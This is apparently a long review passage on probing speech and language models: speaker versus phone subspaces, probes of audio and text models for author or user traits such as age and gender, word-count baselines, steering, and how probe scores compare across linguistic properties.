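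These scores, more than most, need to be compared with a baseline that uses only acoustic measurements. Software computed the pitch labels from the recordings, so a program using the same measurements could score close to 100%. The study also probed for eight emotions, and wav2vec 2.0 Base reached 93.2%. But only about 16% of the corpus comes from collections of emotional speech, and the rest is labelled "neutral", so always answering "neutral" would score roughly 84% or more. A probe could beat that score by recognising the recording conditions of the emotional collections. Because Chiu and colleagues split the data by recording, the same speakers appear in both training and testing.

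### Phones and speakers in separate directions

Any speaker can produce any phone, so an efficient model might store speaker and phone in perpendicular directions. Suppose a vector's first number is 4 for "a" and −4 for "s", and its second is 1 for Ana and −1 for Ben. Ana's "a" is (4, 1) and Ben's "s" is (−4, −1). If each speaker says each sound the same number of times, the speakers' average vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which differ only in the second number. The averages for the phones, (4, 0) and (−4, 0), differ only in the first. Setting the second number to 0 would remove the information about the speaker and keep the information about the phone.

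Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, tested whether recurrent models trained to predict upcoming speech frames represent speakers and phones along perpendicular directions. They averaged the vectors for each of 40 speakers and each of 39 phones, and found the directions along which each set of averages varied most. In the largest model, the average similarity between each of the top 20 speaker directions and its closest phone direction was 0.13, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

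They then deleted all 40 speaker directions from every frame vector, using the same kind of projection that Acevedo and colleagues later applied to sentence vectors. The error rate of a linear speaker probe rose from 0.45% to 82.30%, while that of a phone probe barely changed, from 25.18% to 25.37%. Some speaker information remained, since guessing among 40 speakers would give an error rate of 97.5%. Directions learned from 251 other people raised the speaker error to 65.52%, so such directions partly generalize to new voices. Subtracting each recording's average vector instead raised it slightly more, to 69.04%, but helped less in most tests of telling phones apart.

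The recordings came from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks read by volunteers, mostly at home. Each speaker therefore has a different room and microphone, and some of the "speaker" directions may encode these instead of the voice. The experiment shows that phones are represented separately from the differences between speakers' recordings, which may include more than voice.

In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the test to six models, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. They deleted the speaker directions one at a time, starting with the most important, and found that most of the variation among the phone averages remained in all six models. In each model, layers where phones and speakers were more separate also tended to have higher phone accuracy, with rank correlations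 of 0.54 to 0.78 in the transformers. An untrained HuBERT also showed fairly good separation in its last layers, so training is not the only source of the separation.

The study's most surprising result was that linear probes identified speakers less accurately from the late layers of wav2vec 2.0 and a similar model, data2vec, than from networks with random weights. In the random networks, speaker accuracy rose with depth. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is because each layer mixes in more of the recording, so a single frame comes to resemble an average of the whole, which smooths out differences between phones but preserves the speaker's voice characteristics. If so, a trained model that scores below the random baseline has made the speaker harder to identify.

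It is less clear why only these two models showed the drop. The study's names for them match public versions that their developers had also fine-tuned for speech recognition. If the study used those versions, the fine-tuning may have caused the drop.

*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports that the vector for one frame represents the current phone and the phones before and after it, each in its own set of directions. *Universal Speech Content Factorization* (2026) describes a linear transformation that removed more speaker information than two established models did and identified phones about as well as WavLM.

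### A language model that takes in raw sound

Most audio language models contain a speech encoder like wav2vec 2.0, which processes the sound before the language model receives it. Google's Gemma-4-12B has no speech encoder. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond frames of 640 measurements and converts each frame into a vector with a single linear step. All further processing happens in the same 48 layers that process text.

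In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) ran 4,620 TIMIT sentences through the model and trained linear probes on its starting vectors and all 48 layers. For every property except speaker identity, they tested the probes on speakers who were not in the training data. Several scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes so rare classes count as much as common ones. The baseline always predicts the most common class or, for pitch, the mean.

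| Property | Measure | Best score | Best layer | Layers within 5% of the best | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | R² | 0.93 | 4 | 3–4 | 0.00 |
| Speaker identity | Accuracy | 0.997 | 6 | 3–8 | 0.002 |
| Sex | Macro-F1 | 0.998 | 8 | 1–33 | 0.41 |
| Dialect region | Macro-F1 | 0.25 | 10 | 8–10 | 0.03 |
| Phone, 57 classes | Macro-F1 | 0.65 | 11 | 8–11 | 0.003 |
| Start of a word | Macro-F1 | 0.76 | 11 | 8–12 | 0.47 |

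The order resembles that in dedicated speech models, with acoustic properties first, then the speaker, then phones. In the deeper layers, speaker accuracy falls to 1.6% at layer 24 and 0.4% at layer 48, and the phone score falls to 0.13 and 0.08. Pitch can still be partly predicted at the same two layers, with an R² of 0.46 and 0.24, and sex remains easy to predict.

The identity and sex results differ partly because an identity probe must separate 462 people with about eight training sentences from each, while a sex probe has two classes and thousands of examples. Guessing a speaker's identity from their sex alone would be right about 0.4% of the time, which matches the identity probe's accuracy at the last layer. The model may therefore keep the broad type of voice while the details that separate individuals become hard to extract.

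The dialect result is weaker than it looks in the table. Always naming the most common of the eight regions gives a macro-F1 of only 0.03 because it scores zero on the other seven. Random guessing would give about 0.12, so the probe scores about twice as high as guessing.

The study has no baseline that uses ordinary acoustic features. This matters most for speaker identity, because Reynolds's simple models achieved about the same 99.7% on TIMIT in the 1990s. A baseline would also help interpret the improvement over the starting vectors, where phones score only 0.04. Those vectors are a linear function of the waveform. Turning a waveform upside down leaves its sound unchanged but shifts a linear probe's output in the opposite direction, so such a probe cannot even measure loudness from these vectors. Some of the improvement by layer 11 must therefore come from computing something like a spectrogram,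 and a probe on an ordinary spectrogram would show how much.

### How training decides what a model keeps

A sentence has the same transcript whoever reads it aloud, so representing the speaker at the output does little to help a model trained for speech recognition. *Self-supervised Fine-tuning for Improved Content Representations by Speaker-invariant Clustering* (2023) compared the layers of three speech models. A small recogniser made fewer mistakes when it used layers whose clusters matched phonemes more closely. The rank correlation between this match and the number of errors was −0.90 for phones and −0.82 for words.

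In Pasad and colleagues' study, fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 for speech recognition changed the top layers most. These layers' representations no longer became similar to the input again, and they captured word identity better. Yang and colleagues plotted the vectors of individual phones. The vectors from a speech recogniser no longer grouped by accent, while those from their accent model did, most strongly at layer 9 of 12.

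Training for speaker recognition has the opposite effect. *Disentangling Voice and Content with Self-Supervision for Speaker Recognition* (2023) explains that conventional systems pool the frames over time to keep the speaker's characteristics and average out the content. In Chiu and colleagues' results, the speaker-recognition network matched the best general models on identity but was about 18 points behind them on tempo. A person's tempo varies from one recording to the next, so it doesn't identify them reliably.

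The training task partly determines what information a model keeps. *Normalization through Fine-tuning* (2025) trained wav2vec 2.0 to recognise lexical tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in some languages. The model suppressed information about the speaker's sex, although keeping it would not have harmed tone recognition. A version trained on both tone and sex kept both. In contrast, the largest model from Liu and colleagues kept speaker information that could not help with its task. It had learned to distinguish the true next frames from others by the same speaker, yet a probe could identify the speaker almost perfectly.

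*Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports probes of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 at successive points in training. Phoneme identity developed during training, but pitch and phone boundaries were already decodable from the earliest checkpoints, so a good pitch score is poor evidence of learning.

### Audible to the probe, ignored in the answer

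Audio language models may not use a speaker trait even when it is decodable. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave models recordings with contradictory text, such as a woman's voice with a statement that the speaker is male. Across six models and three kinds of conflict, the answers followed the text in 78% of cases on average.

In Qwen2-Audio, a linear probe predicted the speaker's sex with 100% accuracy from layer 13 of the audio encoder onwards, including at the point where the sound enters the language model. But the team estimated that the text influenced the answer about 18 times as much as the audio did. They then blocked the generated words from attending to the false statement in the text in layers 10 to 21. The share of answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%, so the model could use the voice once the text had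 less influence.

*Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) examined four audio language models. All four strongly represented tone of voice and similar cues in their encoders, but some judged tone mostly from the words and others mostly from how the speech sounded.

### Are speaker traits linguistic properties?

Phoneticians have traditionally treated speaker identity as separate from language. Ladefoged, in *Representing linguistic phonetic structure*, lists attitude, style and personal identity among the non-linguistic aspects of speech. Evidence from brain damage supports this separation. According to *Effects of Speech Clarity on Recognition Memory for Spoken Sentences*, people who lose language abilities after a stroke do not also lose the ability to identify speakers, and some people have trouble recognising voices but not with language.

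There is evidence that listeners use the same sounds to understand speech and to identify the speaker. *Language-independent talker-specificity in first-language and second-language speech production by bilingual talkers* describes an experiment that replaced speech with a few whistling tones. Listeners could still identify the speakers, although the tones preserved only the movements that distinguish phones and removed the usual qualities of the voice. *Reverse Hierarchical Processing of Speech in Talker Identification* reports that people recognise voices better in a language they know. The speaker also affects how listeners perceive speech sounds. *The Role of the Right Hemisphere in Processing Phonetic Variability Between Talkers* reviews evidence that listeners adjust the boundaries between these sounds to each speaker.

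The perpendicular directions in speech models cannot settle whether the traditional view is right, because linguistic properties can also be separated from each other. Acevedo and colleagues, for example, could largely separate grammar from meaning in a text model. A more useful test is whether someone could define the label without mentioning language. Identity could be defined using a passport, and sex using a medical record. Accent has the strongest claim to be a linguistic property because nobody can define an accent without describing how its speakers pronounce words.

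Pitch, accent and microphone all vary with the speaker, so a probe for speaker identity may be using any of them. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reconstructs a model's vectors from a set of properties, whereas a standard probe predicts a property from the vectors. A standard probe therefore needs recordings in which these cues vary independently of the speaker, such as the same person on several microphones and different people on one.

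## Age, gender and other traits of a text's author

An author trait is a fact about the person who wrote a text, such as age, gender or level of education. Speech models can predict some of these traits from the sound of a voice, but a text model has only the written words as evidence.

Author traits are easy to confuse with traits of people the text describes and with traits the author states outright. "My daughter is six" contains an age, but not the writer's. If the author writes "I'm 72", a probe can label the writer as old by detecting the number, which makes the task much like word content. A probe can give evidence that a model infers a trait of the writer only when the text doesn't state that trait.

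Consider an invented message that a dataset labels "older adult":

> Good morning. I turned 71 in March, and my pension forms are due on Friday. Would you kindly explain how one attaches a file to an email?

A probe could get the label right from any of four cues.

| Cue | Where it appears | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "I turned 71 in March" | The text contains the answer, so the model has nothing to infer |
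| Topic | The pension forms | A 30-year-old accountant also writes about pensions |
| Style | "Would you kindly", "how one attaches" | People of any age write formally in formal settings |
| Stereotype | Not knowing how to attach a file | The link with age may be weaker among real people than in the model's training text |

The last cue overlaps with topic and style. Formal wording, for example, becomes a stereotype when a classifier relies on it more than real writers' habits justify.

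### Early probes and the effect of topic

Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *SocioProbe*, probed RoBERTa and a related encoder, DeBERTa, for the gender of people who wrote product reviews and social media posts. For the reviews, they also probed for age, with one class for writers under 35 and another for those over 45. They averaged each text's vectors and trained a small neural network on the averages.

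The gender probe reached an F1 score of 80.68 on Facebook posts by public figures, but only 57.32 on posts by members of the US Congress. The researchers suggest that formal writing reveals less about its author. Topic could also explain the difference, since politicians mostly write about politics, while actors, athletes and musicians write about different things.

The score of 80.68 is also hard to judge because the baseline depends on how F1 was calculated. Women wrote 66.6% of the public figures' posts in the full dataset. If the probing sample kept that share, always answering "woman" would score about 80 if F1 is calculated for women only (2 × 0.666 / (1 + 0.666) = 0.80), and about 40 if F1 is averaged over the two classes. The probe may therefore be hardly better than a constant answer, or twice as good. The study also has no word-count baseline.

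Lauscher and colleagues also compared RoBERTa-style models trained on 1 million to 30 billion words. Scores for author traits rose with the amount of text and had not levelled off at 30 billion words. But the model trained on the most text was also trained on web pages, while the others had only Wikipedia and self-published books, so the kind of text may matter as much as the quantity.

One crude way to control for topic is to use text from a single online forum. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) turned Reddit comments into vectors with a small pretrained encoder and trained simple classifiers to predict traits the users had declared. On average, the classifiers beat always guessing the most common answer by 0.25 in macro-F1 for gender and 0.24 for being under 25. These averages overstate performance across Reddit as a whole, because an earlier search had kept only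 the most promising pairs of forum and trait.

Forums about feminism gave surprisingly weak results for gender, while some about finance gave strong ones. Agarwalla and Sayer note that people in the finance forums discuss their own circumstances and may write things like "I'm a single male". Restricting the data to one forum therefore doesn't remove such outright statements.

### Probing a chatbot for its user's traits

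More recently, researchers have tested whether a chatbot represents the person it is talking to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, probed Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, for its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To get conversations with known labels, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with an assigned trait. The released data contain about 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per trait.

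The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe. Reading probes used the model's vector at the end of an added prompt about the user's trait, while control probes used the vector at the end of the user's own message. The reading probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 and the control probes 0.91 to 0.96. A model might work out a trait only when prompted, so the control probes are better evidence about ordinary conversation.

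Chen and colleagues concluded that the chatbot has an internal "user model". But the labels in their data are traits that a language model was prompted to role-play. A probe trained on these conversations may therefore learn how GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-Chat portrays teenagers, for example, rather than how real teenagers write.

The team built a dashboard that shows users the probes' predictions, and found errors in them that reflected stereotypes. Mentioning a transistor radio might be enough to move a user into the "older adult" category, according to *black box* (2025), an article about the project from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

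### Word counts score almost as high

As a baseline, Garg trained a linear classifier to predict the same labels without a language model. The classifier received only the frequencies of words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters, with less weight on those that occur in many conversations. The table compares its accuracy with that of the published probes.

| Trait | Chance | Reading probe | Control probe | Floor (95% interval) | Floor, user's messages only | Floor, trained on GPT-3.5 and tested on Llama-2-Chat |
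|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.98 | No data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe falls within the floor's interval, and every control probe scores below the floor. The classifier did about as well on the user's messages alone, so the chatbot's replies add little to the cues in what the role-played user wrote.

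The normalised score U is of little use here because the headroom is only 2 to 8 points. U ranges from −0.24 for education to 0.27 for gender across the reading probes, even though every probe is within about 2 points of its floor. Garg therefore relies on the direct comparison.

The last column gives the classifier's accuracy when Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Garg concludes that the classifier relies partly on the writing style of the model that played the user.

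That explanation fits age and socioeconomic status better than gender. When Garg trained and tested the classifier on Llama-2-Chat's conversations alone, it scored 0.93 for age and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. Training it on GPT-3.5's conversations instead lowered those scores by 0.05 and 0.07. For gender, it scored 0.77 when trained on Llama-2-Chat's conversations and 0.76 when trained on GPT-3.5's. Llama-2-Chat's role-played men and women were apparently harder to tell apart by wording in the first place.

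The word-count classifier leaves 10 to 24 points of headroom on the transfer test, enough for a probe to show something beyond word counts. But Garg ran only that classifier on the test, so there are no probe scores to compare.

The published accuracies therefore don't show whether a chatbot has an internal model of the user. A probe could score about 0.98 on a chatbot that combines everything in a conversation into an estimate of the user's age, but also on one that only preserves words such as "homework" and "pension" in its vectors, because the words in these conversations are enough to predict age.

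Garg's reanalysis of a study by Marks and Tegmark provides stronger evidence. Marks and Tegmark had trained probes for truth on statements comparing numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. A classifier trained on the wording of the first set scored 0.49 on the second, which is chance, while the probes reached 0.97. The probes must therefore have used something other than the wording that predicted the answer in training.

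### What steering adds

Chen and colleagues also used the control probes to steer the chatbot. If w is a probe's weight vector for a trait such as "older adult", they replaced a vector h inside the model with

h′ = h + N w,

where N sets the strength of the change. They then asked questions whose best answer might depend on the trait and checked whether the chatbot's answers changed to suit it. They usually did.

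Steering along the probes' directions changes what the chatbot writes, which supports the claim that the model uses whatever these directions encode. Word counts cannot explain this result, because Garg's classifier predicts the labels but has no connection to the chatbot's output.

The study did not test random directions for comparison, but random damage is unlikely to keep producing answers that suit a chosen trait.

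A harder problem is that the directions may encode something other than the trait. In the role-played conversations, a user's age correlates with topic and style, so a direction that separates children from adults may encode simple wording or schoolwork. Adding it would then make the chatbot's answers simpler, and judges would say they suited a child even if the direction did not encode age. To test this, researchers could train a second probe to distinguish simple from complex messages written only by adults, then compare the effects of adding each probe's direction.

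Removing a signal that arises in ordinary use avoids having to add one artificially. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared conversations with and without a demographic cue in five models. The strength of an internal signal correlated with how much the models' recommendations changed, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal for a cue could suppress its influence, often more effectively than a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics, and left general benchmark scores largely unchanged.

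This is good evidence that cues about the user affect a model's output through an identifiable part of its vectors. It is less clear whether that part represents the user's trait. Yan and colleagues could remove the influence of one trait while leaving others intact only for some models and some traits. When several cues appeared together, their internal signals were largely additive, but their effects on the recommendations were not.

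*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues to the same gender only partly agree in how they change a model's behaviour. Their effects should be similar if the model keeps one estimate of the user's gender. The differences may be partly because each cue carries other information. A first name, for instance, also suggests race and social class. The finding doesn't exclude a single internal estimate, but a direction found with one kind of cue may not work for another.

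The speed at which a predicted trait changes is also ambiguous evidence. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a forum post about Llama-3.2 3B, examined conversations in which a new person took over partway through. The predicted age group changed immediately if the text announced the switch, and usually within about one turn if it did not. But a classifier based only on word counts from the latest message would also change its prediction within a turn.

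### Synthetic authors and real ones

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, predicted author traits from a newer kind of model. Qwen3.5-2B stores part of its record of a conversation in a recurrent state, a block of numbers that stays the same size however long the text gets. The team gave the model comments by 300 synthetic authors and predicted each author's age from 8,192 of the state's 4.7 million numbers.

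The predicted age was off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age of the training authors. The prediction was within five years for 47.7% of authors, compared with 24.0% for the median. The team also predicted sex, relationship status and education better than always guessing the most common answer. They tested every prediction on authors absent from the training data.

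Fu and colleagues were studying privacy, so the comparison with the median is reasonable. If somebody can read a user's age from the model's memory, it doesn't matter to the user whether the evidence was a topic or a turn of phrase. As evidence of an internal user model, the result has the same gap as the earlier ones. The commenters are synthetic, and a classifier on the words of their comments might do just as well. The team also changed the model's later decisions by swapping recurrent states between conversations, but those decisions concerned response rules given in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses age.

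Real authors can write in ways that don't match stereotypes about their labelled traits, such as age. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) used three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by writers who had recorded their ages as 17, 28 and 45. The youngest wrote the most formal answer, which begins "Happiness is a concept that has numerous interpretations", while the oldest wrote about season tickets for ice hockey.

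Lee asked six models to match the three answers to the three writers' ages and genders. Random matching would have an average accuracy of one third. In a separate test, the models estimated the ages without a list. In the last column, an estimate is correct if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17.

| Model | All three answers matched to writers (%) | 17-year-old's answer matched (%) | 17-year-old's age estimated (%) |
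|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 92 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 71 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 50 | 17 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 10 | 0 |

The first column averages over the three answers. The weaker models mostly attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman, which fits Lee's explanation that they treat formal, cautious writing as a sign of adulthood. Adding a sentence saying that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models.

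Lee ran more than a thousand sessions, but they all used the same three texts on one topic, so the 94% result shows only that Claude Fable 5 solved one puzzle consistently. The texts also reverse the usual link between age and formality. If older people do write more formally on average, a model that relies on formality will fail on these texts and still do well on most writers. Lee had no human participants for comparison, and the signed originals are lost, so nobody can check the writers' ages again.

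Lee tested only the models' answers and trained no probes. A model could represent the right age and still give the wrong answer, or it could form an estimate only when asked. But the three texts could be a useful test for probes trained on role-played users. If such a probe labels the 17-year-old as an adult, it has probably learned how language models portray teenagers.

### Data that could settle the question

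Garg calls for data in which the wording does not give the trait away. The wording must still contain some evidence of the trait, because a text model receives nothing else. Without evidence of age, for example, no probe could predict age better than chance. The texts need evidence that a capable reader can use but that a word-count classifier cannot learn from the training examples.

A suitable dataset would consist of texts by real people whose traits were recorded independently of their writing. They would all answer the same questions, so that topic could not reveal their age. Researchers would then remove direct references to age, such as "I turned 71", and indirect ones, such as "since I retired". The dataset would include enough teenagers who write formally and pensioners who write casually to check whether a probe relies on stereotypes.

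The test data should contain only people and questions that are absent from the training data, so that the probe cannot score well by learning which answers to a particular question are typical of an age group. Researchers would train a word-count classifier on the same split as a baseline, and ask people to guess the traits to get a rough upper limit on accuracy.

The dataset would also need many authors. Suppose a probe classifies 70% of test authors correctly and the word-count classifier 65%. If we treat the two scores as independent, we need about 670 test authors to reduce the 95% margin of error on their difference to 5 points. Fewer would be enough if the two tend to misclassify the same people. Chen and colleagues' user study had 19 participants, and Fu and colleagues had 300 synthetic authors.

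If the probe beat the floor on such data, steering would become more informative, because researchers could train the direction on texts where age is not correlated with topic. The answers to Lee's exam question are mostly suitable, because the writers recorded their ages, all answered the same question and did not mention their age in the text, but several hundred more writers would be needed.

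## Comparing results across properties

Each property has its own floor and ceiling, so even a single probe score is hard to judge, and ordinary scores for different properties are not on a common scale. Researchers still compare them, and often draw one of three conclusions that require such a scale: that language models encode form better than meaning, that their layers follow the order of linguistic analysis, or that a model relies more on properties with higher scores.

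### Form and meaning

The broadest evidence for the first conclusion comes from *Holmes*. For each of its 208 datasets, Waldis and colleagues trained linear probes on the last-layer vectors of 59 language models. Average scores were higher for morphology and syntax than for semantics, reasoning and discourse. Random variation in training cannot explain the gap, since the standard deviation across five random seeds averaged 0.02.

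Scores for different properties are hard to compare because they are on different scales. The benchmark scores categories by macro-F1 and numerical properties by correlation, then averages the two together. Scores are around 0.3 on datasets with many labels, such as part-of-speech tagging, and 0.6 to 0.9 on those with two. Suppose one task has 50 equally common labels and another has two, so that guessing scores about 0.02 on the first and 0.50 on the second. A score of 0.30 on the first task is then a better result than 0.60 on the second, because it achieves (0.30 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) = 0.29 of the possible improvement over guessing, compared with (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20.

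Even after correcting for guessing, properties differ in how well simple cues predict them. For example, XLM-RoBERTa scored higher on verb number than on noun case, but it eliminated a larger share of the character network's errors on case. Label quality also varies. People were much better at spotting swapped words than odd ones, so a model that exactly matched people would seem much better at word order than at meaning.

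The choice of layer may also bias the comparison against meaning. Acevedo and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-V3, the similarity between representations of paraphrases stayed high from the middle of the network almost to the end, then clearly dropped at the last layer. If other models behave the same way, probes on the last layer will underestimate how well those models represent meaning.

Waldis and colleagues also compared 11 models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions and suitable responses. They scored each model by its mean win rate, which is the share of other models it beats, averaged over datasets.

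| Kind of property | Published average change | Range over the 11 models | Models that rose / fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | +10% | −8% to +41% | 9 / 1 |
| Syntax | +5% | −4% to +15% | 8 / 2 |
| Semantics | −3% | −13% to +6% | 3 / 6 |
| Reasoning | +4% | −8% to +11% | 8 / 3 |
| Discourse | −1% | −13% to +13% | 6 / 4 |

They conclude that tuning improves a model's ability to mimic language more than its ability to understand it. But they group reasoning with meaning, and reasoning improved almost as much as syntax, which fits this conclusion poorly.

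Win rates avoid comparing scores on different scales, but they discard the size of each difference. Suppose five models score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 on morphology. Raising the weakest model's score by 0.05 takes its win rate from 0% to 100%. If the five scores are 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the same improvement leaves its win rate at 0%. Win rates also cannot show which kind of property models represent best, because the average over all models is 50% for every kind.

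Minimal pairs allow a fairer comparison, because guessing scores 50% on all of them. In BLiMP, models do better on agreement than on several phenomena that involve meaning. Graichen and colleagues fitted a regression to 1,557 accuracy scores from other tests, covering 113 languages. Accuracy was above average for parts of speech and agreement, and below average for negation and argument structure. But it was also below average for hierarchical structure, which is purely formal, and lower than for binding and coreference. Models therefore seem to be good at some formal properties, but these results don't show that they know form better than meaning in general.

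### Do layers follow the order of linguistic analysis?

Older language software often worked as a pipeline that tagged parts of speech, parsed the sentence, and then worked out who did what and which expressions referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order. They ran edge probes for eight tasks and summarised each task's position in the layers in two ways.

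The first method gives the probe a weighted average of all the layers and lets it learn the weights. If s_ℓ is the weight of layer ℓ and the weights add up to 1, then

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ × s_ℓ.

The second method trains a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement when layer ℓ becomes available, then

expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ,

where the sums start at layer 1. On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The general order was the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT.

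These averages depend heavily on the mix of easy and hard examples. Suppose a probe scores 80 on the starting vectors, 90 once it can use layer 1, 94 with layer 5 and 96 with layer 10. The improvements are 10, 4 and 2, so the expected layer is (10 × 1 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 10) / 16 = 3.1. If the dataset had fewer easy cases and layer 1 added only 5 points, the expected layer would be 45 / 11 = 4.1. The model would appear to handle the task about one layer higher, although it had not changed.

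Parts of speech are an extreme case. Tenney and colleagues found that 89% of the tags were already correct at layer 0, and the formula leaves these out, so the early position of parts of speech depends on only the remaining 11% or so.

The two measures also give different depths for the same tasks. In the 24-layer BERT, scores for many tasks improved most in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvements to cases that a probe can predict from shallow statistics.

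For semantic relations and proto-roles, the weights were close to uniform. Perfectly uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 would give a centre of gravity of 12, so a property spread evenly over the network would appear to belong to the middle layers.

Individual sentences do not always follow the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, after identifying Toronto as the thing being "smoked". They therefore identified its semantic role before the correct type of name, the reverse of the usual order.

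Other studies of BERT only partly agree. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports that one study found parts of speech easiest to predict from the middle layers, whereas Tenney and colleagues had placed them early. Another study assigned surface properties to the lower layers, syntax to the middle and semantics to the top. Yet performance peaked at the last layer on only one of its semantic tasks, while on three others it peaked around the middle and then dropped considerably. The studies used different sets of tasks, so some of the disagreement may come from the properties tested rather than the model.

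*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) repeated the weighting method on a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT. The probe was not given the order of the layers, but the weights it learned mostly varied smoothly from one layer to the next. This suggests that the models add and remove the relevant information gradually. Niu and colleagues challenged the strict pipeline in 2022. Graichen and colleagues cite that paper for the view that representations change gradually across depth, with overlapping stages instead of separate modules.

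Of the 56 studies in Graichen and colleagues' review that reported where syntactic probes did best, more named the middle layers than any others. Most of these studies described the information there as stronger, not as absent elsewhere. The studies also drew the boundary between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places. Since the review covers only syntax, this count cannot show whether semantic probes do best in later layers.

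Acevedo and colleagues compared grammar and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. They measured similarity on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (sentences have the same nearest neighbours). When they joined the token vectors end to end, sentences with the same grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging the vectors lowered these scores, though they stayed above 0.4, and raised the scores for paraphrases. The way the vectors are combined therefore affects whether grammar or meaning seems more prominent at a given layer.

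Meaning becomes easier to detect after the early layers, so the pipeline describes the average trend fairly well, but it predicts poorly where a model processes a particular sentence. These studies also don't show that the model needs the syntactic analysis to produce the semantic one, because none of them removed syntactic information and checked how this affected semantics in later layers.

### Encoding without need

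A high score also does not necessarily show that a property is important for the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They made three controlled versions of the training data: one in which every main verb was in the past tense, one in which every subject was singular, and one in which every object was singular. Because the controlled property never varied within a version, it could not help the model choose between the three answers.

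They then probed the encoders for the missing distinction on sentences with both values. For comparison, they trained other encoders on the same amount of ordinary data. In each cell below, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second for controlled training. Chance is 50%.

| Encoder | Tense (%) | Subject number (%) | Object number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
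| BiLSTM, averaged | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| BiLSTM-max | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| BiLSTM-last | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

The scores differ by at most 2.7 points, so the probe could not show whether the property had been useful in training. The control was imperfect. The team selected sentences with an automatic parser whose labels matched the probing data only 88% to 89% of the time, so some sentences with the other value probably remained.

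Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, especially for tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the averaged BiLSTM's score fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for tense, but only from 76.5% to 67.7% for subject number and from 72.3% to 63.9% for object number. With random vectors, encoders with ordinary and controlled training still scored about the same, and both were above chance.

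A network can also encode noise. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors encoded it less clearly and did the main task equally well. So a model with spare capacity may preserve much of its input even if the task doesn't require it.

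These experiments show that a property can be decodable without being useful, but not that models trained on ordinary data ignore tense or number. Testing whether they do requires interventions such as amnesic probing. Work using amnesic probing found no correlation between a property's probe score and how much removing the property hurt the model's performance. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that syntactic probe scores did not explain models' performance on syntactic tests.

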